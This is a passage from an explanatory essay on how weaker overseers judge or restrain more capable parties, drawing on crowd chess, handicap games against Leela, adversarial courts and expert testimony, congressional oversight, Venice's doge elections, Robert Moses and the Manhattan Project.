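Chess.com had once guessed that its voting crowds played at a rating above 2650. Rensch gives this figure in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, a report on an earlier game in which about 5,000 voters drew with Anand while he was playing 19 other people. A crowd that strong should average about 80% against a typical international master rated 2400. One defeat can't refute the estimate, but it suggests that a crowd's strength varies and that adding voters doesn't raise it. The crowds that did well were the ones that listened to their analysts.

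### How much of the Carlsen draw was due to pooling?

Slow play narrows the gap between a champion and weaker players even without voting. Much of a champion's advantage lies in calculating quickly without touching the pieces, and at one move a day a weaker player can set up a board and try out moves. The commenter who sided with Kasparov noticed this when he played by email and had trouble beating people rated 1,000 points below him. The champion also has 24 hours for each move but may not use them. Polgar recalled thinking about her game on the way to a holiday in India.

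Computer help is harder to account for. Both sides used computers in 1999, when they were much weaker. By 2025 anyone with a phone could consult a program far stronger than Carlsen, so a few voters posting its suggestions on the forum could have saved the game. But at move five, a third of the crowd voted for a blunder that any program would have rejected at once, and the crowds that lost to Rozman and Polgar could have cheated in the same way. Open computer help hasn't guaranteed success either. World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024) describes a game at a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, where 106,000 people voted among three moves suggested by an AI, with 30 seconds for each vote. They lost to the grandmaster Hans Niemann, who had five minutes for the whole game.

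The coaches, one of whom, Benjamin Bok, is a grandmaster, also helped the crowd draw. So did the nature of chess, because a weaker side that takes no risks can often hold a balanced position. The draw therefore shows that the crowd avoided serious mistakes, but not that it understood the game as well as Carlsen did. That may be good enough for an overseer with a veto, who only has to avoid approving something disastrous.

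### Five champions against AlphaGo

On 26 May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, five Go world champions played as a team against AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The players, Zhou Ruiyang, Tang Weixing, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Chen Yaoye, could discuss every move. AlphaGo won in 254 moves. According to the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going*, the team never had a chance.

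This team pooled its members' judgment without any weak voters. But it played only one game, in a format new to players who normally compete alone, and had to finish that day instead of taking weeks. A Go team also can't aim for a draw, because the usual scoring rules don't allow one. Even so, the champions created no chances at all, while Kasparov's opponents still had chances until move 54.

A plausible explanation is that the five players' errors were correlated. AlphaGo often played moves that surprised professionals, and five players trained in the same tradition would tend to overlook the same ones. Nobody could fill Khalifman's role either, because no human was close to AlphaGo's level. A modern program would presumably do at least as well as the 2017 AlphaGo.

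### What a head start buys

The other way to help a weaker side, besides pooling, is to change the rules in its favour. Chess players have long done this by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Odds are a good measure of structural advantage because they come in fixed sizes.

On 29 November 2025, 19 players at a club in Jerusalem played Leela, a superhuman chess program, in versions adapted for games with a handicap. Most games were at rook odds, meaning that Leela started without one of its rooks. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and played for prize money. Leela moved at blitz speed, on a home computer that handled up to a dozen games at once. In the 31 games at rook odds, against opponents with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.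 The humans scored 29%, which is what they would expect without a handicap against someone rated about 155 points higher.

The organisers estimated how strong a human would have to be for an even match at this speed:

| Leela starts without | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|
| a knight | about 2600 (strong grandmaster) |
| a rook | about 2400 (international master) |
| two knights | about 2000 |

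The two-knight figure is the shakiest, because it rests on five games and some guesswork.

In one respect, the table can be read as showing how many rating points each handicap is worth. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports two blitz matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to deficits of about 340 and 130 points, so getting rook odds instead of knight odds gained him roughly 200 points. This matches the difference between the first two rows of the table. The agreement may be partly luck, since Leela had better hardware in the second match and Nakamura had the first move in more than half of its games. He had expected the larger handicap to help more.

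But the value of a head start depends on who receives it. An extra rook gives a player rated 2400 an even match against a program stronger than Carlsen, so it makes up for a rating gap of at least 400 points and probably far more. It helps a weak player much less. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a player rated about 1100 describes playing Stockfish with an extra rook. The player needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win.

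In the Jerusalem games, a player who started a rook ahead had a winning position and could lose it only by making mistakes. Leela kept the position complicated and recovered a little with each small error, until one serious mistake made the game close. It then usually won. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, on a scale that compares a player's moves with a strong program's. Some players lost with scores above 90%.

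A head start therefore lets a player make some errors and still win. A player who makes few enough errors will win however strong the opponent is, as in the counting game to 21. For everyone else the capability gap still matters, because a stronger opponent is better at setting problems that lead to errors. A slightly larger head start may make little difference to a player who would still make too many errors.

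A handicap helps human players more when they have more time to think. In blitz games at rook odds, with about three minutes a side, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. Comparing these results with Jerusalem, the organisers estimate that humans play about 600 rating points better at the slower speed. They also estimate that halving the 90 minutes or shuffling the starting position would each raise the rating needed for an even match by about 100 points. At the slow speed, humans have held their own with a smaller handicap. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) records that in January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 at knight odds with one game to play, so he must have at least tied the match.

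In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reported a later blitz contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Most tournament players would resign such a position against a competent opponent. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower time limit, three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead of Leela, with a score of 20–14. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs, expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute.

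The same head start also helps less than it used to. Ordinary chess programs choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play from a losing position. The project's members first adjusted Leela to avoid simplifying the position early, then trained versions of it specifically for odds games. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes the trained versions as much stronger. A fairly strong online player, commenting under *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, reported beating Stockfish at rook odds on the first attempt. The same player then tried the version of Leela trained to play without its queen, a much larger handicap, and was losing badly.

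## How do courts judge people and claims that no juror can match?

Unlike chess players, who can see the whole board, jurors see only what others choose, or are forced, to show them. The people who know what happened are usually parties to the case. Courts in the English-speaking world deal with this by letting each side present its own evidence and attack the other's. Economists have worked out when this should reveal the truth, and other researchers have tested how well judges and jurors assess the evidence and arguments they hear.

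### How opposed interests bring out evidence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the outcome. These people can stay silent or be vague, but they can't lie, because anyone can check what they disclose. If their interests are opposed strongly enough, the decision-maker makes the same decision as someone who knew everything, even without considering what they might have left out.

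Suppose a chemical spill has damaged a farm, and a naive judge must set the compensation. Without any evidence, she would award $5 million. A soil test would add $3 million, a log showing that the company ignored a leak would add $1 million, and a survey showing that part of the field was already barren would subtract $2 million. A judge who had seen all three would award $7 million.

If only the company can present evidence, it shows the judge the survey and she awards $3 million. If only the farmer can, she awards $9 million. When both can, the farmer produces the test and the log, the company produces the survey, and she awards $7 million. No other award is stable, because if it is higher, the company must be holding back the survey and would gain by producing it, and if it is lower, the farmer must be holding something back. The judge has to understand each document she is given, but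 she doesn't have to know where to find it.

A judge who hears from only one party can sometimes do as well as one who hears from competing parties, if she is suspicious. If she knows the company tested the soil and it won't show her the result, she can assume the worst, which gives the company a reason to disclose any result but the worst one. But she has to know what tests the company ran and what it wants her to believe. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition between the parties can replace this sophistication, which an overseer facing a much abler party may well lack.

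But the two sides disclose only what helps at least one of them. Suppose another document shows that the company once paid the farmer to keep quiet about an earlier spill. Neither side wants the court to read it, so neither discloses it, even if it matters a great deal to the neighbours.

The evidence also has to be checkable, like a soil test that another laboratory can repeat and unlike a conversation that two witnesses remember differently. Both sides need comparable access to it, too. The log is in the company's files, and if the farmer never learns of it, the award is $6 million instead of $7 million. US courts reduce this problem through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial.

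### Two partisans or one neutral investigator?

Somebody usually has to find the evidence before a court can judge it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason to prefer two investigators who each want to win over a single neutral one. They assumed that nobody can see how hard an investigator works, and that pay can depend only on the final decision.

For example, suppose a search for evidence on either side of a dispute succeeds 60% of the time. Evidence for one side alone changes the decision, but evidence for both sides cancels out and leaves it as it was. A neutral investigator who earns a bonus when the decision changes has a 60% chance of earning it by searching one side, but only a 48% chance by searching both (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The second search takes more work and lowers the expected pay. A bonus for leaving the decision unchanged doesn't encourage searching either,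 because the investigator can earn it by doing nothing.

Suppose the court hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who doesn't search earns nothing, while one who searches has a 24% chance of being paid even if the other also searches (0.6 × 0.4), so a large enough payment will make both search.

Each side shows the court a skewed sample of the evidence it finds. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with an idealised neutral investigator who averages all the evidence. They found that neither is always better.

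The accuracy of an adversarial court depends heavily on whether both sides can afford to investigate equally thoroughly. Suppose test results scatter around the truth in a bell curve, each side shows the court only the result that most favours it, and the court takes the midpoint. If both sides run the test equally often, their exaggerations cancel on average. But if the company runs it 100 times and the farmer three times, the company's chosen result will be about 2.5 standard deviations from the truth on average, and the farmer's about 0.8. The midpoint will then be off by roughly 0.8 standard deviations in the company's favour on average. Demougin and Deffains found in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still thought the inquisitorial procedure might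 be better, because a defendant's wealth largely limits what the defence can investigate in an adversarial system.

One side may also know more than the other. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, showed that hearing both parties is better than having an arbitrator investigate alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Hearing both is better because the arbitrator can choose which party bears the burden of proof.

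To see why, suppose the company has a 90% chance of knowing whether its chemical killed the crops, and the farmer has a 30% chance. Suppose also that both answers are equally likely at the start, and that anyone who has favourable proof will show it. If the chemical was harmless, neither side shows proof only when the company doesn't know, which is 10% of the time. If the chemical was to blame, neither side shows proof only when the farmer doesn't know, which is 70% of the time. So when neither side shows proof, the odds are seven to one that the chemical was to blame, and the court should rule against the company unless the company can prove the chemical was harmless.

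An overseer can use this rule with only a rough idea of who knows more. Criminal courts don't follow the rule. The defendant often knows best what happened, but the prosecution bears the burden of proof, because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one.

### How can a layperson choose between two experts?

The judge in these models can understand any piece of evidence once somebody produces it. This often isn't true of technical evidence, and a jury may have to choose between two experts who contradict each other in terms it can't follow. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/two-experts problem and listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

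1. The experts' arguments. A juror who can't follow the science may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject. But a quick, well-rehearsed witness can make the same good impression and be wrong.
2. Agreement from other experts. Numbers mean little if everyone on one side is repeating the same teacher.
3. Assessments of the experts by other experts, including degrees and professional accreditation. The juror then has to decide whose assessments to trust, and in a well-funded case both witnesses will have impressive credentials.
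4. Interests and biases. A juror can discount an expert whose income depends on the answer. In court, however, both sides usually pay their experts, and a whole profession can share a bias.
5. Track records. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can look up on the day. Goldman thought this might be the layperson's best evidence. It is of little help when the question is new or the answer won't be known for decades.

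The second item has caused some dispute. If a follower agrees with everything a leader says, true or false, the follower's agreement gives a juror no new information. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that the general principle behind Goldman's objection is false. If a follower would catch 30% of the leader's mistakes and otherwise always agrees, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the leader is right by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. This is the same issue as the effective number of votes on a panel, and a juror can't easily tell how independent the experts are.

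Using any of these clues well also takes some expertise. For example, a record of correct predictions is unimpressive if the predictions were easy, and an outsider may not know whether they were. A dishonest expert can also build a good record on purpose by being right about everything a layperson can check.

### How often do judges and juries agree?

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries were hearing. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials. Judge and jury agreed in 75% of them. In 17%, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 2% it convicted someone the judge would have acquitted. The remaining juries could not reach a verdict.

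This rate of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because judges and juries both convicted in most cases and would have agreed almost 60% of the time by chance. But if jurors couldn't follow difficult cases, they should have disagreed with judges more often in those cases, and Kalven and Zeisel found that they didn't. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg et al., 2005) found nearly the same rate of agreement in more than 300 trials from four parts of the United States. Complicated evidence and law explained little of the disagreement, which seemed to arise mostly because judges needed less proof than juries to convict.

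A judge and jury can agree and both be wrong, though. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, they reached opposite verdicts in 19% of trials. One of them was wrong each time, so their error rates must have averaged at least 9.5%. They also hear the same witnesses, so the same lie may fool both. And a judge usually knows no more about chemistry or accounting than the jurors do.

Medical negligence trials allow a better test, because researchers can compare verdicts with the opinions of doctors who have reviewed the treatment. *Doctors and Juries* (Peters, 2007) surveyed such studies. Defendants won 80–90% of trials when reviewers thought the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70% when it was borderline, and about half when it was strong. So verdicts follow expert opinion, but loosely. However, the sides settle most clear cases before trial, so the ones that reach a jury are probably harder than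 average.

### Can judges and jurors spot bad science?

In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to screen scientific evidence before a jury hears it. It suggested they consider whether the theory is falsifiable, meaning that a test could show it to be wrong, along with the method's error rate, peer review, and general acceptance among scientists. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges about these criteria. Most supported the screening role, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% clearly understood error rates.

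Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff ran a more direct test in 2000, with 144 Florida judges. Each judge read about an expert's study in a sexual harassment case. Some read about a sound version of the study, and others read about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group (a comparison group that didn't get the treatment). The flaws made no reliable difference to whether judges would admit the testimony.

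If judges admit flawed science as evidence, the other side's lawyers and experts are supposed to expose it. In a 2009 experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Núñez, 248 adults eligible for jury service read about a trial without such help. They rated a study lower when it had no control group, but they missed two other flaws, including an experimenter who could have biased the results.

Adding an opposing expert did not solve the problem. Lora Levett and Kovera reported in 2008 that mock jurors who read an opposing expert's testimony became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, whether the original study was good or bad. This is a poor result for the adversarial process, which relies on jurors recognising a flaw once the other side has pointed it out. In 2015, Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination did help jurors notice a missing control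 group.

A missing control group may be unusually easy to explain. Most people can see within a minute why you can't credit a medicine with a recovery if nobody checked how many people recover without it, but other flaws take much longer. The experiments also used short written or recorded trials, which give jurors less information than weeks in court would.

Courts can avoid the contest between hired experts by appointing an expert of their own. American judges seldom do this. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging reported in 1993 that only about one in five of the federal judges they surveyed had ever appointed an expert. Those who had done so nearly always decided in line with the expert's advice. The expert has then in effect decided the case, and there may be nobody in the courtroom who can catch a mistake.

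Australian courts developed a compromise known as concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The two sides' experts first meet to write down where they agree and disagree. The judge then leads a discussion in which they testify together and can question each other. This saves the judge from working out what the dispute is about, and experts find it harder to bluff in front of a colleague than a lawyer. Judges who have used it tend to like it, but the evidence for it is mostly participants' opinions rather than comparisons with cases where somebody knows the right answer.

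### Two trials about cryptocurrency

The Manhattan jury that convicted Sam Bankman-Fried in 2023 had little technical disagreement to resolve. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX with him, testified that the exchange's code let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, take out more money than it had put in. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she had drawn up seven versions of its balance sheet to hide from a lender how much Alameda had borrowed from FTX's customers. As customers rushed to withdraw their money, Bankman-Fried posted publicly that FTX was fine.

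This was close to the situation Milgrom and Roberts describe. The witnesses knew nearly as much as Bankman-Fried did, and they had a reason to talk because they had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences. The same hope gave them a reason to exaggerate, but jurors could check their accounts against the spreadsheets, messages and code.

The case did raise one hard question, whether FTX could eventually have repaid everyone. Jurors would have had to value a mix of investments and obscure digital coins to answer it, but they didn't need to. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the appeals court found the repayment claim didn't matter given the evidence of fraud. Taking customers' money by lying is a crime even if the thief intends to return it.

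Two years later, another Manhattan jury heard the case of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors accused them of stealing about $25 million in 12 seconds on Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency transactions. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and anyone can see many of the orders waiting to be added. Programs called sandwich bots use a legal but unpopular practice to profit from large orders. A bot buys just before such an order, raising the price the customer pays, and sells just after it.

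The brothers set a trap for the bots. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, gives the steps as the judge later described them:

1. The brothers placed eight orders as bait, and sandwich bots bundled their own trades around them.
2. The bots' trades went into a proposed block. A program called a relay passes such blocks to a validator, the participant who adds the next block to the ledger. The validator has to sign a summary of the block, called a header, before seeing what is in it.
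3. The brothers were acting as the validator. They signed a header in which two important fields contained only zeros.
4. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents anyway.
5. The brothers replaced some of the transactions with their own, which left the bots holding nearly worthless tokens.

Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 after the jury deliberated for three days without reaching agreement. In notes to her, the jurors described sleepless nights and said that half of them had burst into tears. One juror said they agreed on the facts but struggled with how the law applied to them (Insurance Journal, 2025). IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* quotes a juror as saying, "Finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us."

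Some observers put more of the blame on the technology. DL News mentions the trial's technical complexity as well as the legal uncertainty, and Blockworks' opinion piece *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* argues that juries need more background on systems like Ethereum. The juror's account of the main difficulty seems more likely to be right. The brothers didn't deny what they had done, as Yona points out in *Jury Deadlocked on Alleged Cryptocurrency Heist by MIT-Educated Brothers*. Half the jurors had master's degrees, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Bros’ Mistrial Was Such an ‘Emotional Burden’ for Deadlocked Jurors*.

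The legal question was hard. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement that could influence the person who receives it. Prosecutors argued that the zeros were a lie, and that any validator implicitly promises to behave legitimately. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, replied in a brief supporting the brothers that validators agree to no rules and that everyone expects them to pursue their own profit.

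Prosecutors asked for a new trial to begin as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025), but it never took place. On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers of every charge. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she ruled that the evidence could not support a conviction even when read in the light most favourable to the government. The relay's software had never read the two false fields, so the zeros had not influenced anything and could not be material. Clarke added that she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken some other law.

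| | Bankman-Fried, 2023 | Peraire-Bueno brothers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the sides disputed | whether he knowingly deceived customers, investors and lenders | whether an admitted trick was fraud |
| What jurors had to understand | who said what to whom, and where the money went | what a validator's signature communicates, and to whom |
| Standard they had to apply | familiar: you may not lie to people to get their money | unsettled: no court had tried a case like it |
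| Result | guilty on all counts in under five hours | no verdict after three days, then acquittal by the judge |

Two trials can't prove much, but they suggest that a jury can cope with a defendant's cleverness more easily than with an unsettled rule. In the second trial, the adversarial process brought out the facts, as Milgrom and Roberts would predict, but it could not give the jurors a standard for judging those facts. The farm example avoids this problem by assuming that the judge already knows what each document is worth.

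Clarke's ruling also shows that technical and legal understanding are hard to separate. At least one juror was presumably willing to convict on evidence that Clarke found insufficient. A small fact about software decided the case, and jurors could see why it mattered only if they knew that a lie nobody reads doesn't count as fraud.

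## How have states restrained officials abler than their masters?

A court judges one dispute and then moves on to another, but governments depend on their experts for years and often can't act without them. Max Weber, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, thought this put rulers in a weak position. In *Bureaucracy* (English translation, 1968), he compared a political master facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert, whether the master was a king, a parliament or a whole people with the right to remove officials. Officials also widen the gap by keeping what they know secret. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them.

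Weber thought rulers could sometimes prevail over expert officials. Being indispensable doesn't make people powerful, he pointed out, since slave-owning economies couldn't do without slaves. A ruler can easily replace a difficult official when plenty of others want the job, and can have several experts argue over a decision so that each keeps the others in check. Even the most gifted officials may be replaceable. When Bismarck left office after decades of dominating German politics, he was surprised to see the ministers he had made dependent on him carry on as usual.

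### Controlling powers instead of methods

James Madison proposed a remedy in *The Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay arguing for the new US Constitution. He recommended giving the members of each branch of government the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted each branch to depend as little as possible on the others for its pay, because otherwise its independence would be "merely nominal".

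Madison's scheme limits what officials may do but lets them work out how to do it. Suppose a brilliant general wants money for a campaign that no legislator understands. Legislators would need something close to the general's skill to judge the campaign, but to enforce a rule against spending without a vote, they need to know only whether they voted for the money and whether it left the treasury. If they control the treasury's books, they can answer those questions about as easily for a brilliant general as for a mediocre one.

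The legislators can still decide badly, because they can have a veto without knowing when to use it. The scheme also needs branches that want different things. If the general and the legislature's leaders belong to the same faction, their ambitions may not conflict. And the scheme restricts only the powers that somebody thought to restrict, which gives an able official a reason to look for others.

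### Police patrols and fire alarms

To use a veto well, legislators have to find out what officials are doing. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways for the US Congress to do this. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect agencies' work on their own initiative, through audits, hearings and visits. In "fire alarm" oversight, they make it possible for citizens and interest groups to find out what an agency is doing and complain, and then act on the complaints. The paper argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, and that critics were wrong to take the shortage of patrols as a sign of neglect.

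Patrols take a lot of time, and an inspector may not recognise a problem. The people an agency harms often know exactly what went wrong, but they have their own interests and may lie. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modelled a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal but can't tell whether it is better than the existing policy. The legislator hears from someone who can tell, and the paper identifies four things that can let the legislator learn from this person.

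Suppose an agency proposes a fishing quota, and a fleet owner tells a committee that the quota would be worse than none.

- **A penalty for lying.** If the fine is $200,000 and there is a 10% chance that someone will expose a lie, lying costs $20,000 on average. The committee can then rule out a lie told for a smaller gain, but not one told to save a million dollars.
- **Shared interests.** If the owner wants the same outcome as the committee, the owner has no reason to mislead it.
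- **A chance of verification.** A conservation group that wants the quota would be glad to catch the owner in a lie. Lupia and McCubbins suggest encouraging rival alarms of this kind, much as a court hears opposing parties.
- **Costly action.** If the agency spent two years preparing the quota, it presumably expects the quota to change a good deal. This tells the committee that the proposal matters, though not whether it is good.

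If all four are missing, the committee learns nothing from the complaint. If inspecting the agency directly is also too expensive, delegating a decision to the agency amounts to giving up control of that decision. Legislators can often create these conditions without learning the official's trade, which partly answers Weber. But people don't complain about a harm they haven't noticed. FTX's customers, for example, had little reason to complain until they tried to withdraw their money.

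### Who guards the guardians?

Inspectors and complaints departments also need someone to watch them. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) discussed the old worry that every guard needs another guard, without end. He thought the chain could stop in several ways.

Voters can serve as the final check by removing elected supervisors who ignore inspectors' bribe-taking. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the second watching the first, the third watching the second, and the first watching the third. Some people, whom Hurwicz called intervenors, are honest on principle and have enough power or standing to make others behave.

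Self-interest may be enough even without such people. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up the chain of command. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and had the culprits arrested. Nobody had elected these officials, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

Hurwicz worried mainly about guards being dishonest, rather than being outwitted. The circle works only if being watched makes a guard behave, and it fails if all three fail to notice the same deception. Voters also depend on someone else to expose the corruption.

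### How Venice bound its doge

Venice applied similar safeguards to its head of state, the doge. The doge held office for life, and the city's noble families feared that one of them would make the position hereditary. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, they chose the doge by a procedure that alternated lotteries and votes.

| Stage | By lot | By vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Great Council of nobles is cut to 30, then to 9 | The 9 choose 40, each needing 7 votes |
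| 2 | The 40 are cut to 12 | The 12 choose 25, each needing 9 votes |
| 3 | The 25 are cut to 9 | The 9 choose 45, each needing 7 votes |
| 4 | The 45 are cut to 11 | The 11 choose 41, each needing 9 votes |
| 5 | | The 41 choose the doge, who needs 25 votes |

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*, a translated chronicle of the 1268 election, gives eight votes instead of nine for the second stage. It also describes an eleven-year-old boy drawing wax balls from a hat, some containing a slip of parchment that marked an elector. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2020) concludes that the procedure seems designed to stop any family or clique from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control.

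The lotteries made bribery unreliable, because nobody knew whose vote would count. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, worked out the odds for two rival factions whose members always vote together. A faction with seven of the nine seats in the first group can choose all forty members of the next, one with three to six has to negotiate, and one with two or fewer has no say. By their formula, a candidate who had bought 60% of a large electorate would become doge only about 67% of the time, whereas he would be certain to win a simple majority vote. The disadvantage is that a candidate who had bought only 40% would still win about a third of the time.

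A clever faction could still exploit the rules. In 1423 Francesco Foscari received 17 of the 41 votes on the ninth ballot and 26 on the tenth. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, which drove others towards Foscari, and then suddenly switched to him. He held office for 34 years, longer than any other doge. The tactic was possible because the Venetians at first voted on candidates one at a time. They later voted on all of them at once.

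Other rules restrained the doge after the election. Two councillors, and later six, one from each district, worked alongside him. He also had to sign a promise listing what he could not do, and the promise grew from about a dozen pages to more than three hundred, according to History Walks Venice's *The Doge*. A committee revised it after each doge's death, when no doge could object. Voters also tended to prefer old men. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that doges elected under the 1268 rules served an average of 6.85 years, compared with 11.35 years for earlier ones.

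Marin Faliero tried to escape these limits. He was about 80 when the electors chose him in September 1354, after a long career as a governor, commander and diplomat. Within months he was plotting with commoners who blamed the nobles for a naval defeat by Genoa. The conspirators planned to murder the leading nobles on 15 April 1355 and proclaim Faliero prince. Many modern historians think he believed Venice needed a single strong ruler, and doubt the traditional story that he was avenging an insult to his wife.

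Some of the conspirators revealed the plot. The Council of Ten, a security committee whose members served for a year, arrested the ringleaders and posted guards around the city. Faliero, who had been one of the Council's heads several times, confessed, and the Council executed him on 17 April.

Informers saved the republic, acting as what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire alarms. Because of them, the Council did not have to work out what Faliero was thinking, but a smaller or better-organised plot might have had no informers. Venice is good evidence that divided powers can restrain ambitious leaders for centuries, but much weaker evidence about large differences in ability, because the nobles who watched the doge included former admirals and ambassadors with careers like his.

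### Robert Moses and the bond contract

Robert Moses was unusually good at getting things built and at writing laws. He never won an election, but between 1924 and 1968 he served under several mayors and governors, running agencies that built many of the parks, bridges and highways in and around New York City.

According to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Moses drafted the 1924 bill that set up a park commission for Long Island. The bill let the commission acquire land by "appropriation", a harmless-looking word that referred to an old law allowing the state to take possession of land outright. It also gave the commission's president, who was to be Moses, a six-year term, when governors served for two. The legislators passed the bill without noticing how much power it granted.

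His most effective device protected the Triborough Bridge Authority, which he chaired. It worked like this:

1. A legislature creates a public authority to build something, such as a bridge. The authority borrows the money by selling bonds and repays the bondholders from tolls. Lawmakers expected such an authority to hand over the bridge and close once it had paid off its debt.
2. In the late 1930s, Moses drafted amendments that let Triborough issue new bonds to replace old ones and spend its tolls on further projects. As long as it kept borrowing, it never had to close.
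3. Moses wrote the authority's powers into its contracts with the bondholders.
4. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. Lawmakers therefore could not easily take those powers back while the bonds were outstanding, even though they had granted them in the first place.

The tolls also gave Moses an income that no mayor or legislature had to approve. Madison wanted officials to be financially independent so they could resist each other, but Moses used his independence to resist all the other officials. He employed a large staff of engineers, so when federal money became available, the city often had no plans ready except his. The authority kept its files closed to the public, which fits Weber's point about secrecy.

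In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt's administration threatened to withhold federal money from Triborough unless Moses left its board. Moses told the newspapers, and Roosevelt backed down after a public outcry. But in 1939 the War Department rejected a bridge that Moses wanted between Brooklyn and Manhattan, arguing that an enemy could bomb it and block the route to the navy yard. The city got a tunnel instead. Moses could not get around this veto by drafting legislation, because the federal government held it.

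In 1962 Moses threatened to resign from his state posts, a tactic that had worked on other politicians, and the governor, Nelson Rockefeller, accepted his resignation. John Lindsay, who became mayor in 1966, tried to take over Triborough but failed in the state legislature. In 1968 Rockefeller merged Triborough into a new transport authority. Chase Manhattan Bank, whose president was Rockefeller's brother David, had sued on behalf of the bondholders to stop the merger, but it settled in return for a higher interest rate on the bonds. Moses had supported the merger, expecting an important role in the new authority, but became a consultant with no real power.

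The contracts had protected Moses for some thirty years, but legally the protection belonged to the bondholders, who could give it up for a price. The arrival of a governor so well placed to negotiate with them seems partly luck. Later historians, including Kenneth Jackson, have judged Moses more favourably than Caro did and argued that he was less powerful than the book suggests. Even so, his career shows how badly a legislature can do when it relies on an official it is supposed to control to draft its laws.

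### Dividing knowledge in the atomic project

Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the American atomic bomb project from 1942, had to manage some of the best physicists in the world. He controlled their money, materials and access to secret work. He also let most people learn only what they needed for their jobs. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thousands of operators adjusted dials on uranium-separation machines without knowing what the machines were for.

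Groves made sure he had experts to set against the physicists. He hired the chemical company DuPont to build reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, that the physicists in Chicago had designed. DuPont's engineers insisted on room for about 500 more uranium-filled tubes than the roughly 1,500 in the design, and some of the physicists complained about the delay. In September 1944 the first reactor started up and then shut itself down within hours. A by-product, xenon, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going, and the operators needed the extra tubes to overcome it. The engineers had wanted the extra room in case the physicists had missed something, though they hadn't predicted this problem. An overseer can allow for mistakes in this way without being the better physicist.

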